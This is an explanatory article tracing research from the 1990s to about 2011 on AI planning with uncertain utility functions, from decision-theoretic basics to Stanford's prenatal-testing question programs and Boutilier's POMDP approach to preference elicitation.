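# Uncertain utility functions in AI planning before alignment research

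## Utility functions and the difficulty of asking for one

Planning with an uncertain utility function means choosing actions on a person's behalf without fully knowing what that person wants. Between the 1990s and about 2011, researchers at Stanford, Toronto and elsewhere wrote programs to do this, for uses ranging from advice on prenatal testing to the allocation of computer servers. The programs included the uncertainty in their calculations, so they could compare the benefit of asking another question with the benefit of acting immediately. Some researchers assigned probabilities to the utility functions a user might have. Others used only upper and lower bounds and looked for the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, later took up a similar idea but drew rather little on this earlier work.

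### Outcomes and expected utility

Decision theory separates what may happen from how much a person cares about it. An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, as far as that person cares. In prenatal diagnosis, for instance, one outcome is a second-trimester test, then a miscarriage due to the test, then an inability to conceive later. A utility function attaches a number to every outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles meet certain conditions of consistency has such a function, and always prefers the gamble with the higher average. For a decision d, this average is the expected utility:

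EU(d) = Σ P(o | d) × u(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o. P(o | d) is the probability of the outcome if the person takes decision d, and u(o) is its utility.

*Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013), a 1993 conference paper that went online in 2013, uses the example of a host deciding whether to hold a party outdoors or indoors. The outdoor party has utility 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, while the indoor party has utility 0.57 in sunshine and 0.67 in rain. If the probability of rain is 0.4, the outdoor party has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 and the indoor party has 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.61, so the host should hold the party indoors, though the margin is small.

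The zero and the unit of these numbers are conventions. Suppose the host multiplies every utility by 100 and subtracts 50. The two expected utilities become 10 and 11, and indoors still has the higher one. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant leaves the ranking of all gambles unchanged, so a person's choices cannot be used to determine which version of the function is the true one. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly give different numbers for the same temperature but the same answer about which day was hotter. The usual convention gives the best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0. A utility of 0.67 then places an outcome between one person's own best and worst, but doesn't measure how strongly that person feels compared with anyone else.

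### The standard gamble

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory also suggests a way to measure utilities. In a standard gamble, an interviewer offers a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the lottery's expected utility is p. If the person finds the two options equally attractive, the sure outcome's utility must also be p.

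*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a clinical example of such a question. The patient imagines living with a condition that limits her activities in some specific way. A new drug, taken once, cures the condition p percent of the time and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer asks, "Would you take the pill?" A patient who says yes at 95 percent and no at 85 percent has a utility between 0.85 and 0.95 for life with the condition. One answer gives only a bound, so the interviewer must vary p until the answer changes. Interviewers most often lower p in small steps, but they may also halve the remaining interval each time or alternate between high and low values.

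Eliciting utilities in this way turned out to be harder than estimating probabilities. A doctor can take the risk of miscarriage after amniocentesis from medical records or a specialist and use the same figure for many patients. A utility function belongs to one person, so the interviewer has to start again with every user, and there are no experts to ask, as Chajewska and Koller observed in *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013, dating from 2000). Clinicians often avoided this work by applying a single "universal" utility function to all their patients. One result was the blanket recommendation of prenatal testing for women over 35. Chajewska, Koller and Parr analysed a decision model of prenatal testing and found that the best course depended considerably on the utility function, especially on the woman's attitudes to the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome and the risk of a miscarriage,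 which a rule based on age alone ignores.

The answers are unreliable. Different elicitation methods produce very different utilities for the same person, as researchers had documented well by the end of the 1980s. Leslie Lenert and colleagues reported in 1998 that even within the standard gamble, the final number depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the values of p. People need training before they can answer at all, and a significant percentage of them still contradict themselves afterwards. They make the most mistakes when p is close to the point of indifference, which is where the usual procedure always ends, because the interviewer adjusts p until the answer flips.

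A large number of outcomes also makes a utility function hard to elicit. Chajewska and Koller described a prenatal outcome by five attributes: which test the woman had (three possibilities), the condition of the fetus (two), whether and how the pregnancy ended early (three), what she knew about the fetus (three) and whether she could have a later pregnancy (two). These combine into 108 outcomes, of which 66 remained after they simplified the problem and dropped the very unlikely cases. Interviewers in this domain got through about ten outcomes an hour, so eliciting a complete utility function would take between six and seven hours. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that the chance of inconsistent answers rises sharply after the first few questions, so most of a long interview would produce poor data.

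An analyst can shorten the interview by assuming that the utility function is a sum of smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few attributes. The utility of a holiday might be one number for its cost, plus one for the weather, plus one for the hotel. For the 108 prenatal outcomes, Chajewska, Koller and Parr gave a decomposition that needs only 27 numbers. But earlier researchers who looked for simple sums in databases of patients' utilities rarely found them. Asking patients to supply the decomposition does not work well either, because the utility of "no miscarriage" has no clear meaning until the other four attributes have values too, whereas people can estimate the probability of rain on its own.

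### Value of information and regret

If nobody will sit through the whole interview, an adviser has to act on a partial utility function and choose the questions carefully. Ronald Howard had published a measure of a question's worth in 1966. The value of information is the expected gain in decision quality from learning an answer before deciding:

VOI = Σ P(answer) × (best EU given that answer) − (best EU now)

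The host of the party can use it to calculate the value of a perfect weather forecast. With probability 0.4 the forecast is rain, and the host moves indoors for a utility of 0.67. With probability 0.6 it is sunshine, and the host goes outdoors for a utility of 1. The expected utility is 0.868, against 0.61 without the forecast, so the forecast is worth 0.258. An answer that could not change the decision has no value in this sense, even if it interests the person asking.

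The unknown quantity in the formula can be the host's own preferences instead of the weather. Poh and Horvitz applied the same reasoning to this case and called the activity of thinking further about those preferences "preference refinement". Their host is unsure what utilities further thought would produce for the two indoor outcomes. The utility could be from 0.62 to 0.72 for rain and from 0.52 to 0.62 for sunshine. The expected utility of the indoor party could therefore be between 0.56 and 0.66, while that of the outdoor party stays at 0.60. Further thought helps only if the indoor figure falls below 0.60. Under the distribution that Poh and Horvitz used, this happens about one time in three, and the gain is then at most 0.04.

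The average gain comes to about 0.004. Poh and Horvitz printed 0.027, which must be a slip, because a gain of at most 0.04 that occurs one time in three cannot average more than about 0.013. In a parallel example, the host could refine a probability of rain that lay somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, and they valued that effort at 0.022. The printed figures imply that the host should think harder about preferences, but after the correction, refining the probability of rain is worth about five times as much. The numbers are invented, but they show that an adviser can compare the value of a question about tastes with that of a question about facts in a common unit.

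Regret is a related quantity. It is the utility a person loses by taking a decision d instead of the best one for the person's true utility function u:

Regret(d, u) = (best EU under u) − EU(d) under u

If the indoor party's true utility to the host is 0.56, staying indoors has a regret of 0.04. If it is 0.60 or higher, the regret is zero. Averaged over all the utilities the host might have, the regret of staying indoors is again about 0.004. The two figures agree because the expected regret of the best current decision always equals the value of learning the utility function completely. An adviser with probabilities over utility functions can therefore use expected regret to judge whether to stop asking. An adviser who has only bounds on the utilities cannot compute an average and may use the largest possible regret instead, as the minimax regret methods from Toronto do.

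### Planning in the 1990s

The party involves a single choice, while planning research deals with long sequences of choices. For most of its history, the field did not use utilities. In classical AI planning, a programmer specified a goal, the program searched for a series of actions that would reach it, and all plans that reached it counted as equally good. Decision-theoretic planning, which attracted many AI researchers in the 1990s, replaced the goal with expected utility. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) explained its appeal in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey first published in 1999: actions may have uncertain effects, the planner may have incomplete information, some plans consume more resources than others, and sometimes there is no well-defined goal.

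The standard model was the Markov decision process, or MDP, which came from operations research. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the action for every state. In the most common version, the value of a policy π is its expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

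V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here R is the reward function, s and a are the state and action at each step, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now adds about 5.9 to the total. A whole history of states and actions counts as an outcome, and its utility is its discounted sum of rewards.

Boutilier and colleagues illustrated the model with an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. In one version, the robot earns 10 at every step when no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and loses 1 for each action other than staying put. In a short run in which a letter arrives and the robot delivers it, the robot earns 20 and loses 4 for its actions, for a total of 16. The additive form cannot express some ordinary preferences without a more detailed state description.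 For example, a user can ask that no letter wait longer than ten minutes only if the designer adds waiting times to the state. In return, the designer needs one number for each state and action instead of one for each possible history. That still requires many numbers, since even this textbook example has 400 states, made up of five robot locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts.

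Boutilier and colleagues chose the figure to encourage delivery, and did not discuss how anyone would find out that a step with no mail outstanding is worth ten moves to this particular user. Their statement of the classical MDP problem begins "given a value function", and the planner's task is to find the policy that maximises it. The pressing worry at the time was computation. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of features, many AI researchers doubted that MDP methods could cope, and most of the survey is about compact representations and faster algorithms. In operations research a trained analyst often built the model by hand, but the AI planners wanted automatic solutions for "users who lack the expertise of a decision analyst", who are the people least able to write down a reward function unaided.

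### Early proposals to treat utility as uncertain

A few researchers had already questioned the assumption that the utility function is given in advance. From the mid-1970s on, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed a theory of "adaptive utility", in which a decision maker is unsure of his own utility function and learns about it from experience by Bayesian updating. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) treated early exploration as an investment in information, in which a person who invests more in the first periods can determine the form of his utility function sooner. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008), a doctoral thesis that took up the theory again, noted that it had received little attention or development since its introduction.

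Their decision maker learns about himself by living through the results of his choices, but a medical adviser has to learn about somebody else, usually before an irreversible treatment. Holly Jimison at Stanford worked on this second problem. In 1992 she and three colleagues proposed representing uncertainty about the key utility parameters explicitly, to help explain medical decision models to their users. *A Representation of Uncertainty to Aid Insight into Decision Models* (Jimison, 2013), an earlier paper cited by the date of its online copy, describes a program for patients with angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The program was meant for use during the consultation, when doctor and patient might be weighing bypass surgery against medication.

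Jimison assigned a distribution to every probability and utility in the model. At first these distributions describe all patients with chest pain, and each answer narrows them to a more similar group. A sedentary patient, for example, probably minds occasional angina less than an active one does. The program ranks its questions by value of information and weighs this against the burden of asking each one. Age and sex add almost no burden because they are already in the chart. Asking how many blocks a patient walks in a day adds a little more, and a full set of standard gambles adds the most. When the burden of a question exceeds its value, the program suggests stopping. Throughout, it recommends the treatment with the highest mean expected utility and uses the spread of the distributions to guide its questions.

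This design lets a patient contribute to the estimate of her utilities without thinking about lotteries. But it requires knowing how utilities vary across the population and how they correlate with facts such as a sedentary life. With a few exceptions, nobody had collected such data for clinical use, so Jimison used an expert's subjective judgement for the starting distributions.

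## Advice on prenatal testing: a probability distribution over a patient's utilities

Miriam Kuppermann, a researcher in San Francisco, collected the kind of data that Jimison had lacked. She interviewed pregnant women about the possible results of prenatal testing and shared the records of 70 of them with a group at Stanford. Between 1998 and 2000, Urszula Chajewska and her Stanford colleagues used the records in three papers, which all aimed to advise a new patient after a handful of questions. They first sorted the women's utility functions into groups, then estimated a probability distribution over the functions, and finally wrote a program that used such a distribution to choose its questions by value of information.

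### The decision and its strategies

A patient in their model first chooses between chorionic villus sampling (CVS), amniocentesis and no test. She then decides whether to end the pregnancy, knowing the result if she was tested. Both tests can detect Down's syndrome and both can cause a miscarriage. CVS carries the higher risk but is more accurate and available earlier in pregnancy. A miscarriage or a termination may also reduce her chances of a later pregnancy. The 108 outcomes already described cover the possible results of these decisions and risks.

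A strategy is a plan that covers every test result. One strategy is to have CVS, stop testing if the result is negative, and otherwise have amniocentesis, ending the pregnancy only if that result is positive too. The program finds the best strategy by laying out the choices and chance events in order as a decision tree and working backwards from the final outcomes. At each choice, it keeps the branch with the highest expected utility, and at each chance event, it averages the branches' expected utilities, weighted by probability.

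The mother's age affects this calculation through the probability of Down's syndrome, which rises steeply with age. Her utilities are a separate input. American guidelines adopted the blanket rule of testing from 35 in the 1970s, partly because amniocentesis was cost-beneficial from about that age. The rule accounts for differences in probability between women but assumes they all have the same utilities.

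### Matching a patient to a group

In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, a 1998 paper, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013) assumed that most patients' utility functions are of a few kinds, so an adviser could find out which kind a new patient has and skip the full interview. They used a simplified model with 22 outcomes and 18 strategies. Their scale ran from 0, for the woman's death, to 1, for a healthy baby after a pregnancy in which she knew throughout that the baby was unaffected. Comparing two women's utilities requires a lowest point that means the same to both, and they assumed that death does.

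They also had to decide what makes two utility functions alike. The simplest measure compares the functions outcome by outcome, but it gives a very rare outcome as much weight as a common one. Two women can disagree strongly about a rare outcome and still have the same best strategy. Chajewska and colleagues therefore measured the harm done by using one woman's function to advise another. If u is the patient's true utility function and v is the function borrowed from someone else, the utility loss is:

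UL(u, v) = EU of the best strategy for u − EU of the best strategy for v, both calculated with u

The regret of borrowed advice is the expected utility a patient loses by following advice based on someone else's utility function. Suppose Anna's expected utility is 0.90 with testing and 0.80 without it, while Beth's is 0.85 with testing and 0.86 without it. Advice based on Beth's function would lead Anna to skip the test and lose 0.10. Advice based on Anna's function would lead Beth to take the test and lose 0.01. They defined the distance between two functions as the average of the two losses, which is 0.055 here.

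The program starts with each woman in her own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. When few enough groups remain, it picks as each group's representative the member whose best strategy causes the least utility loss across the whole group. It forms the groups separately for each age, because age changes the probabilities and therefore the losses.

The program assigns a new patient to a group by asking her yes-or-no questions. In some she compares two outcomes, and in others she compares an outcome with a lottery that has a stated probability, which is easier than finding the probability at which she would be indifferent. At each step the program picks the question that best separates the groups in the database. It avoids lotteries whose probability is close to many of the recorded utilities, since answers near the point of indifference are unreliable.

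Fifteen of the 70 records had gaps, so the experiments used the other 55. Only four of the 18 strategies were best for any of these women, and the same four appeared in every age group. One suited women who were relatively unconcerned about having a child with Down's syndrome, and another suited women who were very averse to it. A third suited women who equally feared having a child with Down's syndrome and aborting a healthy fetus. The fourth suited women who greatly feared aborting a healthy fetus and placed a very high value on knowing early. Chajewska and colleagues called these descriptions crude, because women with the same best strategy could still have very different utility functions. For some women the same strategy was best at every age, while for others it changed from one age group to the next. A cut-off at 35 would give the wrong advice to many of the women whose best strategy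 does not depend on age.

The program asks a teenager at most six questions and a 45-year-old at most five, whereas a full interview would have to find an exact utility for each of the 22 outcomes. Down's syndrome is so rare among teenagers' babies that only an extreme view of having an affected child without a test can change the usual advice to do nothing, and the program may ask a teenager about that outcome with three different lotteries. At 45, the questions are about attitudes to abortion and miscarriage.

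To test the advice, Chajewska and colleagues formed the groups from part of the database and measured the utility loss on women they had left out. The loss fell steadily as they used more data, but stayed higher at age 45 than at younger ages. A plausible reason is that Down's syndrome and miscarriage are more probable at 45, so small differences in a woman's utilities change her best strategy. Four groups were enough to distinguish the four strategies, but women who share a best strategy do not always give similar answers, so the loss was lower with somewhat more groups. It rose again when there were too many.

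After the last question, this program treats a patient as a copy of her group's representative. It doesn't estimate what she might lose if she differs from the representative, and it places even a woman unlike any of the 55 in one of the groups. Chajewska and colleagues planned to calculate an upper bound on this loss and ask more questions where the bound was too high. The program also ignores the loss from a mistake when it chooses questions, trying only to separate the groups cleanly. Confusing two groups whose members hardly care which strategy they follow counts as much as confusing two groups for whom the difference is large.

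### Learning a distribution from a database

Calculating an expected loss requires probabilities, which Chajewska and Koller set out to learn from the same database. They treated the utility of each outcome as a random variable, as a forecaster treats tomorrow's temperature. They assumed that the population consists of a few types of people, and that utilities within each type follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve centered on the type's average. The distribution for the whole population is then a mixture of these Gaussians. Nobody observes which type a woman belongs to, so the program has to infer it.

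The program also infers whether the utility function of each type is a sum of smaller functions. Earlier researchers had looked for sums in which each attribute appears only once. Chajewska and Koller allowed the smaller functions to overlap, as in this example with four attributes A, B, C and D:

u(A, B, C, D) = u₁(A) + u₂(B, C) + u₃(C, D)

If each attribute has three possible values, there are 81 outcomes, but 17 numbers specify the whole function. An interviewer who knows the decomposition can ask about 17 well-chosen outcomes, calculate the utilities of the other 64, and then ask a few more questions to check that the decomposition fits the patient.

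Their program fits the model by alternating between two steps. It first uses its current estimates to calculate how probable each type is for each woman and what her smaller functions probably are, allowing for random error in her answers. It then uses these results to revise the averages and spreads for each type, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. An outer loop searches over decompositions. It adds an attribute to one of the smaller functions, removes one or introduces a new function, and keeps the change if the data then support the model better, allowing for the extra complexity.

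Chajewska and Koller's main experiment used the 51 women who had completed the entire interview. Each woman had valued 22 outcomes by two methods, the standard gamble and a visual scale. Because elicitation methods disagree so much, the researchers analysed the answers from each method as a separate database, and they treated outcomes the women had not valued as missing. For both databases, the best model had three types of women, and models scored higher when the types had different decompositions than when they shared one. Some of the links made intuitive sense, such as the one between a woman's feelings about losing the pregnancy and her chances of having another.

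However, the researchers' own tests on artificial data give a reason to doubt the details. In a small problem with 12 outcomes and a single type of person, the program needed between 100 and 750 people to recover a decomposition with overlapping functions. With two types, it needed between 1,000 and 5,000 to get the decompositions right or nearly right. With only 10 to 100 people, it always produced one type with a simple sum and another with no decomposition, regardless of the true structure. The real database had 51 women, whom the best models divided into three types. Chajewska and Koller accepted that it was too small to reveal the true structure of the population's utilities. Different women may have different decompositions, but a database this small could have produced that finding even if they didn't.

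An approximate distribution can still be useful. If a woman's answers are very improbable under the model, the interviewer can check whether she is tired or has misunderstood. If they are merely noisy, the model can adjust them towards the answers of similar women. Its most important use is as a prior, an estimate of a new patient's utilities before she has answered any questions. The quality of the prior depends on who is in the database. Kuppermann's subjects came from counselling sessions at a prenatal diagnosis centre and had not yet decided which test to have or, in some cases, whether to have one. A prior learned from them may be a poor guide to the utilities of women who would never consider a test.

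### Choosing the next question

The third paper, by Chajewska, Koller and Parr, combined a prior of this kind with the decision tree. For a new patient, their program finds the best strategy given its current information and estimates how much utility she can expect to lose by following it. If the expected loss is below a threshold, the program recommends the strategy and stops. Otherwise it asks her one question, updates the distribution with her answer and repeats the process.

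Finding the best strategy is easy even though the utilities are uncertain. Expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities, so averaging over all the utility functions that the patient might have simply replaces each utility with its mean:

E[EU(s)] = Σ P(o | s) × E[u(o)]

Here s is a strategy and o is an outcome. If an outcome's utility to the patient is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, the program enters the mean, 0.6, in the tree and treats it as certain. Before the patient answers any questions, she therefore gets the advice for an average woman of her age, much as she would under the blanket rule. Averaging also assumes that the numbers mean the same thing for different women, which later critics questioned.

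The expected loss depends on the spread of the distribution as well as its mean. The program estimates the loss by drawing many complete utility functions at random from the current distribution. For each function, it solves the decision tree to find the best strategy and calculates how much worse the current recommendation would be for a patient with that function. It then averages these differences. An exact calculation is impractical because the program would have to map out the region of utility functions in which each strategy is best. For the estimate, a standard statistical inequality gives a number of draws sufficient for any desired confidence.

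If the loss is too high, the program asks a standard-gamble question with a fixed probability p, and the patient's choice shows whether the outcome's utility is at least p. This is called a bound query, and p is its split point. For each question, the program picks the outcome and split point whose yes-or-no answer has the highest value of information, so it can switch between outcomes instead of staying with one until the answer changes.

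This value is myopic, meaning the program evaluates each question as if it were the last. Considering all possible series of questions would take far too long, and other researchers soon tried to improve on this approximation. The 2002 paper *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* nevertheless called the work of Chajewska, Koller and Parr the "chief exception" in a little-explored area.

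A small example shows how the calculation works. Option A has an unknown utility u, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Option B has a utility of 0.5. The mean of u is 0.5 too, so at present both options have an expected utility of 0.5. Now suppose that the program asks, "Is u at least 0.5?" A yes has probability 0.5 and raises the mean of u to 0.75, so the program recommends A. A no lowers the mean to 0.25, and the program recommends B. The value of the question is:

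0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.125

Asking whether u is at least 0.8 is less useful. A yes now has a probability of only 0.2 and raises the mean to 0.9. A no leaves a mean of 0.4, so the program recommends B:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.08

In this example the value at any split point p is p(1 − p)/2, which is highest at 0.5. The question at 0.5 is also worth as much as learning u exactly, because either answer determines which option is better. The expected loss is then zero, and the program can stop asking. After a no at 0.8, u could still lie between 0.5 and 0.8, where A would be better. The expected loss is then about 0.056, so with a threshold of 0.02 the program would have to ask again.

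Another way to choose questions is to reduce uncertainty about the utilities themselves. Abbas (2004), in *Entropy methods for adaptive utility elicitation*, proposed asking whichever question most reduces entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. His aim was to determine the utilities with the fewest questions, which can require quite different questions from making a good decision. Suppose B is worth 0.9 instead of 0.5. The entropy rule still splits the range of u in the middle, where the answer is most informative. But even a yes at 0.5 raises the mean of u only to 0.75, so the recommendation remains B and the answer has no value for the decision. The most valuable split point is now 0.9, where the question is worth only 0.005. Recommending B at once has an expected loss of the same size, so with a threshold of 0.02 the program would not ask anything.

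### Why the best question lies at a tie

A split point can be any number between 0 and 1, and the program cannot calculate the value of infinitely many questions. Chajewska, Koller and Parr proved that it need only consider points at which two strategies tie. The proof depends on how a strategy's expected utility changes with the utility of a single outcome o:

EU(s) = P(o | s) × u(o) + a constant contributed by the other outcomes

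On a graph with u(o) on the horizontal axis, every strategy is a straight line. In the example, option A's line rises, option B's is flat, and they cross at 0.5.

Suppose the program recommends strategy S after a no and strategy T after a yes, and the two lines cross at c. If the split point p is higher than c, a patient whose utility lies between c and p answers no and gets S, although T would be better for her. Lowering the split point to c gives T to exactly these patients and changes nothing for the others, so the average result improves. If p is lower than c, raising it to c helps in the same way. After the split point moves, another strategy may be best for one of the answers, but the program would switch to it only if that improved the result further. In the example, a split at 0.8 gives option B to the 30 percent of patients whose u lies between 0.5 and 0.8. They lose 0.15 on average,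 which lowers the average over all patients by 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, the difference between the two values calculated above, 0.125 and 0.08.

Only some crossings are candidates. As the split point moves from 0 to 1, the mean of u(o) rises both after a no and after a yes. Once a strategy stops being the best after a given answer, it can't become the best again after that answer, because two straight lines cross only once. With m strategies in contention, there are therefore at most 2m − 1 candidates. For 50 strategies, that is at most 99 split points, compared with 1,225 pairs of strategies.

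It remains to show that m is manageable. The number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the size of the decision tree. A test with ten possible results, each followed by a choice between two actions, already allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies. But most of them are not the best at any value of u(o). Chajewska, Koller and Parr called a strategy viable if it is the best at some value, and proved that there are never more viable strategies than nodes in the tree. (A node is a choice, a chance event or a final outcome.)

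The proof follows the order in which the program solves the tree. Each final outcome contributes one straight line. At a choice, the program takes whichever branch is highest at each value of u(o). This produces a bent line made of pieces of the branches' lines, and no original piece can appear twice. At a chance event, the program averages the branches, and the average bends only where one of the branches bends. Either way, there are no more straight pieces than the branches had altogether. When the program reaches the start of the tree, there are no more pieces, and so no more viable strategies, than nodes. The tree for the ten-result test has 31 nodes: one for the result, ten for the choices and 20 for the final outcomes. Each choice adds at most one bend, so no more than 11 of the 1,024 strategies are viable.

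These arguments assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so that an answer about one does not change the means of the rest. Chajewska, Koller and Parr thought this unlikely in practice. A woman's utilities for two outcomes that both involve a child with Down's syndrome, for example, probably rise and fall together. The arguments still work with a Gaussian distribution, because a change in one utility shifts the means of the others in proportion and the lines stay straight. The lines are no longer straight if the distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, or if an answer has cut off part of a Gaussian. In those cases the program approximates the distribution with a single Gaussian to choose its question, but uses the more accurate distribution to decide whether to stop. The approximation may lead to a less useful question, but it does not distort the estimate of the loss.

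### The test on 51 women

Chajewska, Koller and Parr tested the program by five-fold cross-validation on the utility functions of 51 women from Kuppermann's study. They divided the women into five groups and tried the program on each group in turn, using a distribution estimated from the other four. They ran the test separately for each possible age of the mother, but because the database was so small, they assumed that utilities do not change with age and used all the women for every age. They compared two stopping thresholds, the tighter being an expected loss of 0.02. The ranges in the table show how the averages varied with age.

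| | Looser threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

If 0 stands for the patient's own death, as in the 1998 study, a loss of 0.02 is as bad as adding a 2 percent chance of death to an otherwise certain best outcome. By that standard the average results at the tighter threshold are good, and nine yes-or-no questions are far fewer than a full interview requires. But the threshold applies to the average loss over the program's probability distribution for the patient's utilities, so an individual patient can lose more than the threshold. At the looser threshold, the program stopped too early for at least one woman and gave her advice that was 0.28 worse than the best available.

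The older method of matching patients to groups had an average loss of about 0.03 on the same problem. The new program achieved a similar loss at the looser threshold and a much lower one at 0.02, with far fewer questions in both cases. It also estimated its own error, which the 1998 method did not. The program usually overestimated the loss, especially early on, when the distribution was broad, and the estimate approached the true figure as the answers came in. Chajewska, Koller and Parr therefore considered it "safe" against stopping too early, although the loss of 0.28 shows that this was only generally true.

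The comparison with 108 outcomes makes the saving look somewhat larger than it was, because each woman had valued only 22 outcomes and a complete record of the available data would have required only those 22 utilities. The researchers did not explain how they supplied the remaining values for the test. They also used the simplest distribution, a Gaussian in which all the utilities are independent, since 51 women were too few to estimate anything more complex reliably. The reported results did not use the mixtures and decompositions that Chajewska and Koller had learned from the same database. With independent utilities, the program cannot use a woman's answer about one outcome involving Down's syndrome to estimate her utility for another, so it may have to ask about both.

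With a larger database, the program could have learned these connections. It could also have adjusted the prior to facts about the patient, as Jimison had proposed for angina. Practitioners had noticed, for instance, that women who know a child with Down's syndrome are more likely to give a low utility to having one. Chajewska, Koller and Parr suggested this adjustment as an extension, along with the more controversial idea of including a probability that a patient's preferences will change over time.

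A larger database would not solve the problem of mistaken answers, because the program treats every answer as certain. If a patient's utility for option A in the earlier example is 0.55 and she mistakenly answers no at 0.5, the program rules out every value from 0.5 upwards, recommends B and stops with an estimated loss of zero. She actually loses 0.05, and the program asks no further questions that could correct the mistake. The test could not reveal this weakness because the program took its answers from the stored utility functions, which did not produce the errors that a tired or inconsistent patient might make.

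Chajewska, Koller and Parr found some evidence that real patients would make fewer mistakes than in an ordinary standard gamble. The split point of the first question was on average 0.41 away from the woman's actual utility, well clear of the error-prone region around it. The distance fell to 0.21 for the second question and 0.13 for the third, and averaged 0.21 over 20 questions. The researchers also proposed reducing the value of a question by a penalty for its difficulty. The penalty would be larger for a question near the likely point of indifference, and smaller for a second question in a row about the same outcome than for a return to an outcome discussed earlier. This would help the program avoid errors, but the program would still have no way to recover from one.

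## Two problems with the first method: one question at a time, and utilities on different scales

Craig Boutilier, the Toronto computer scientist who had co-written the survey of decision-theoretic planning, found two problems with the Stanford program's method. A program that evaluates each question as if it were the last can overlook questions that help only in combination. A program that averages over utility functions can also change its advice when one of the functions is rescaled, even though rescaling changes no preferences. He addressed the first problem in 2002 and the second in 2003.

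### Elicitation as a partially observable MDP

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats the whole interview as one planning problem. The planner in an ordinary MDP always knows the current state, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it receives only observations that depend on the state. It uses them to maintain a probability distribution over the states, called its belief. For example, a robot that cannot tell which corridor it is in can assign a probability to each corridor and revise the probabilities whenever it passes a door.

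In Boutilier's model, the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout the interview. The program can ask a question, which has a cost and produces an answer, or it can take a final decision. A final decision ends the interview and earns its expected utility to the user. The value of a belief P is the value of the best action available:

V(P) = the larger of
(1) the best EU under P
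(2) the highest value, over all questions q, of −c(q) + γ Σ P(r | q) V(Pᵣ)

Here c(q) is the cost of question q, r is a possible answer, and Pᵣ is the belief after that answer. A myopic program replaces V(Pᵣ) with the highest expected utility it can get by deciding right after the answer. In the POMDP, V appears on both sides of the equation, so the value of a question includes the value of any later questions that the answer makes worthwhile.

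The cost of a question can represent the user's mental effort, the time it takes or the computation involved. The discount factor γ also penalizes each question, because asking it delays the final decision. In one of Boutilier's experiments, a question cost 0.01 and γ was 0.95, so delaying a decision worth 0.8 by one question would lose 0.04, four times the explicit cost.

The model also allows for wrong answers, whereas the Stanford program treated every answer as certain. In the earlier example, option A has a utility anywhere between 0 and 1 and option B is worth 0.5. Suppose that 3 percent of answers are wrong. After a no to whether A is worth more than 0.5, the model still gives a probability of 0.03 to utilities above 0.5. If the program repeats the question and gets a yes, the two answers cancel and the probability returns to 0.5. The program can therefore correct a mistake, but asking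 again may not be worthwhile. After the first no, the expected loss from recommending B is only 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075, which is less than the penalty for asking a question in any of Boutilier's experiments, so the patient who values A at 0.55 and answers no by mistake would still get B.

Boutilier kept the error rates fixed for each type of question to simplify the presentation. Real users make most of their mistakes near the point of indifference, so with a fixed rate the program gives too much weight to answers there and too little elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. But a patient who has misunderstood a question will probably give the same wrong answer the second time, and the program will wrongly count the repetition as further evidence.

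The reward in this model is the user's own expected utility. Boutilier pointed out that a seller could use the same method for its own profit, learning a customer's utility function to predict what she will buy. She would then have a reason to hide her preferences, and the interview would become a game between her and the seller. He left this case for later work, along with utility functions that change over time.

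### Questions that help only in combination

Boutilier constructed an example with seven outcomes to show how a myopic program can fail. Six of the outcomes form a ring, and the user has a favourite pair of neighbours on it. Each outcome in that pair has a utility between 0.9 and 1, and each of the other four has a utility between 0 and 0.1. The program considers all six pairs equally likely to be the favourite. The seventh outcome is a safe alternative with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8. For each pair of neighbours, there is a decision that produces one or the other with equal probability, and one further decision always produces the safe outcome.

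Every outcome on the ring belongs to two of the six pairs, so its mean utility is 1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.35. At the start, each of the six risky decisions is therefore worth 0.35 and the safe decision 0.75. Suppose the user answers yes when asked whether the second outcome is worth at least 0.9. Her favourite pair must then be the first and second outcomes or the second and third. The second outcome now has a mean utility of 0.95, and each of its neighbours is equally likely to be worth about 0.95 or 0.05, a mean of 0.5. The decision that produces the first or second outcome is now worth (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, still slightly less than the safe one.

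| What the program knows | Best risky decision | Safe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting belief | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| One outcome is outside the favourite pair | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One outcome is in the favourite pair | 0.725 | 0.75 |
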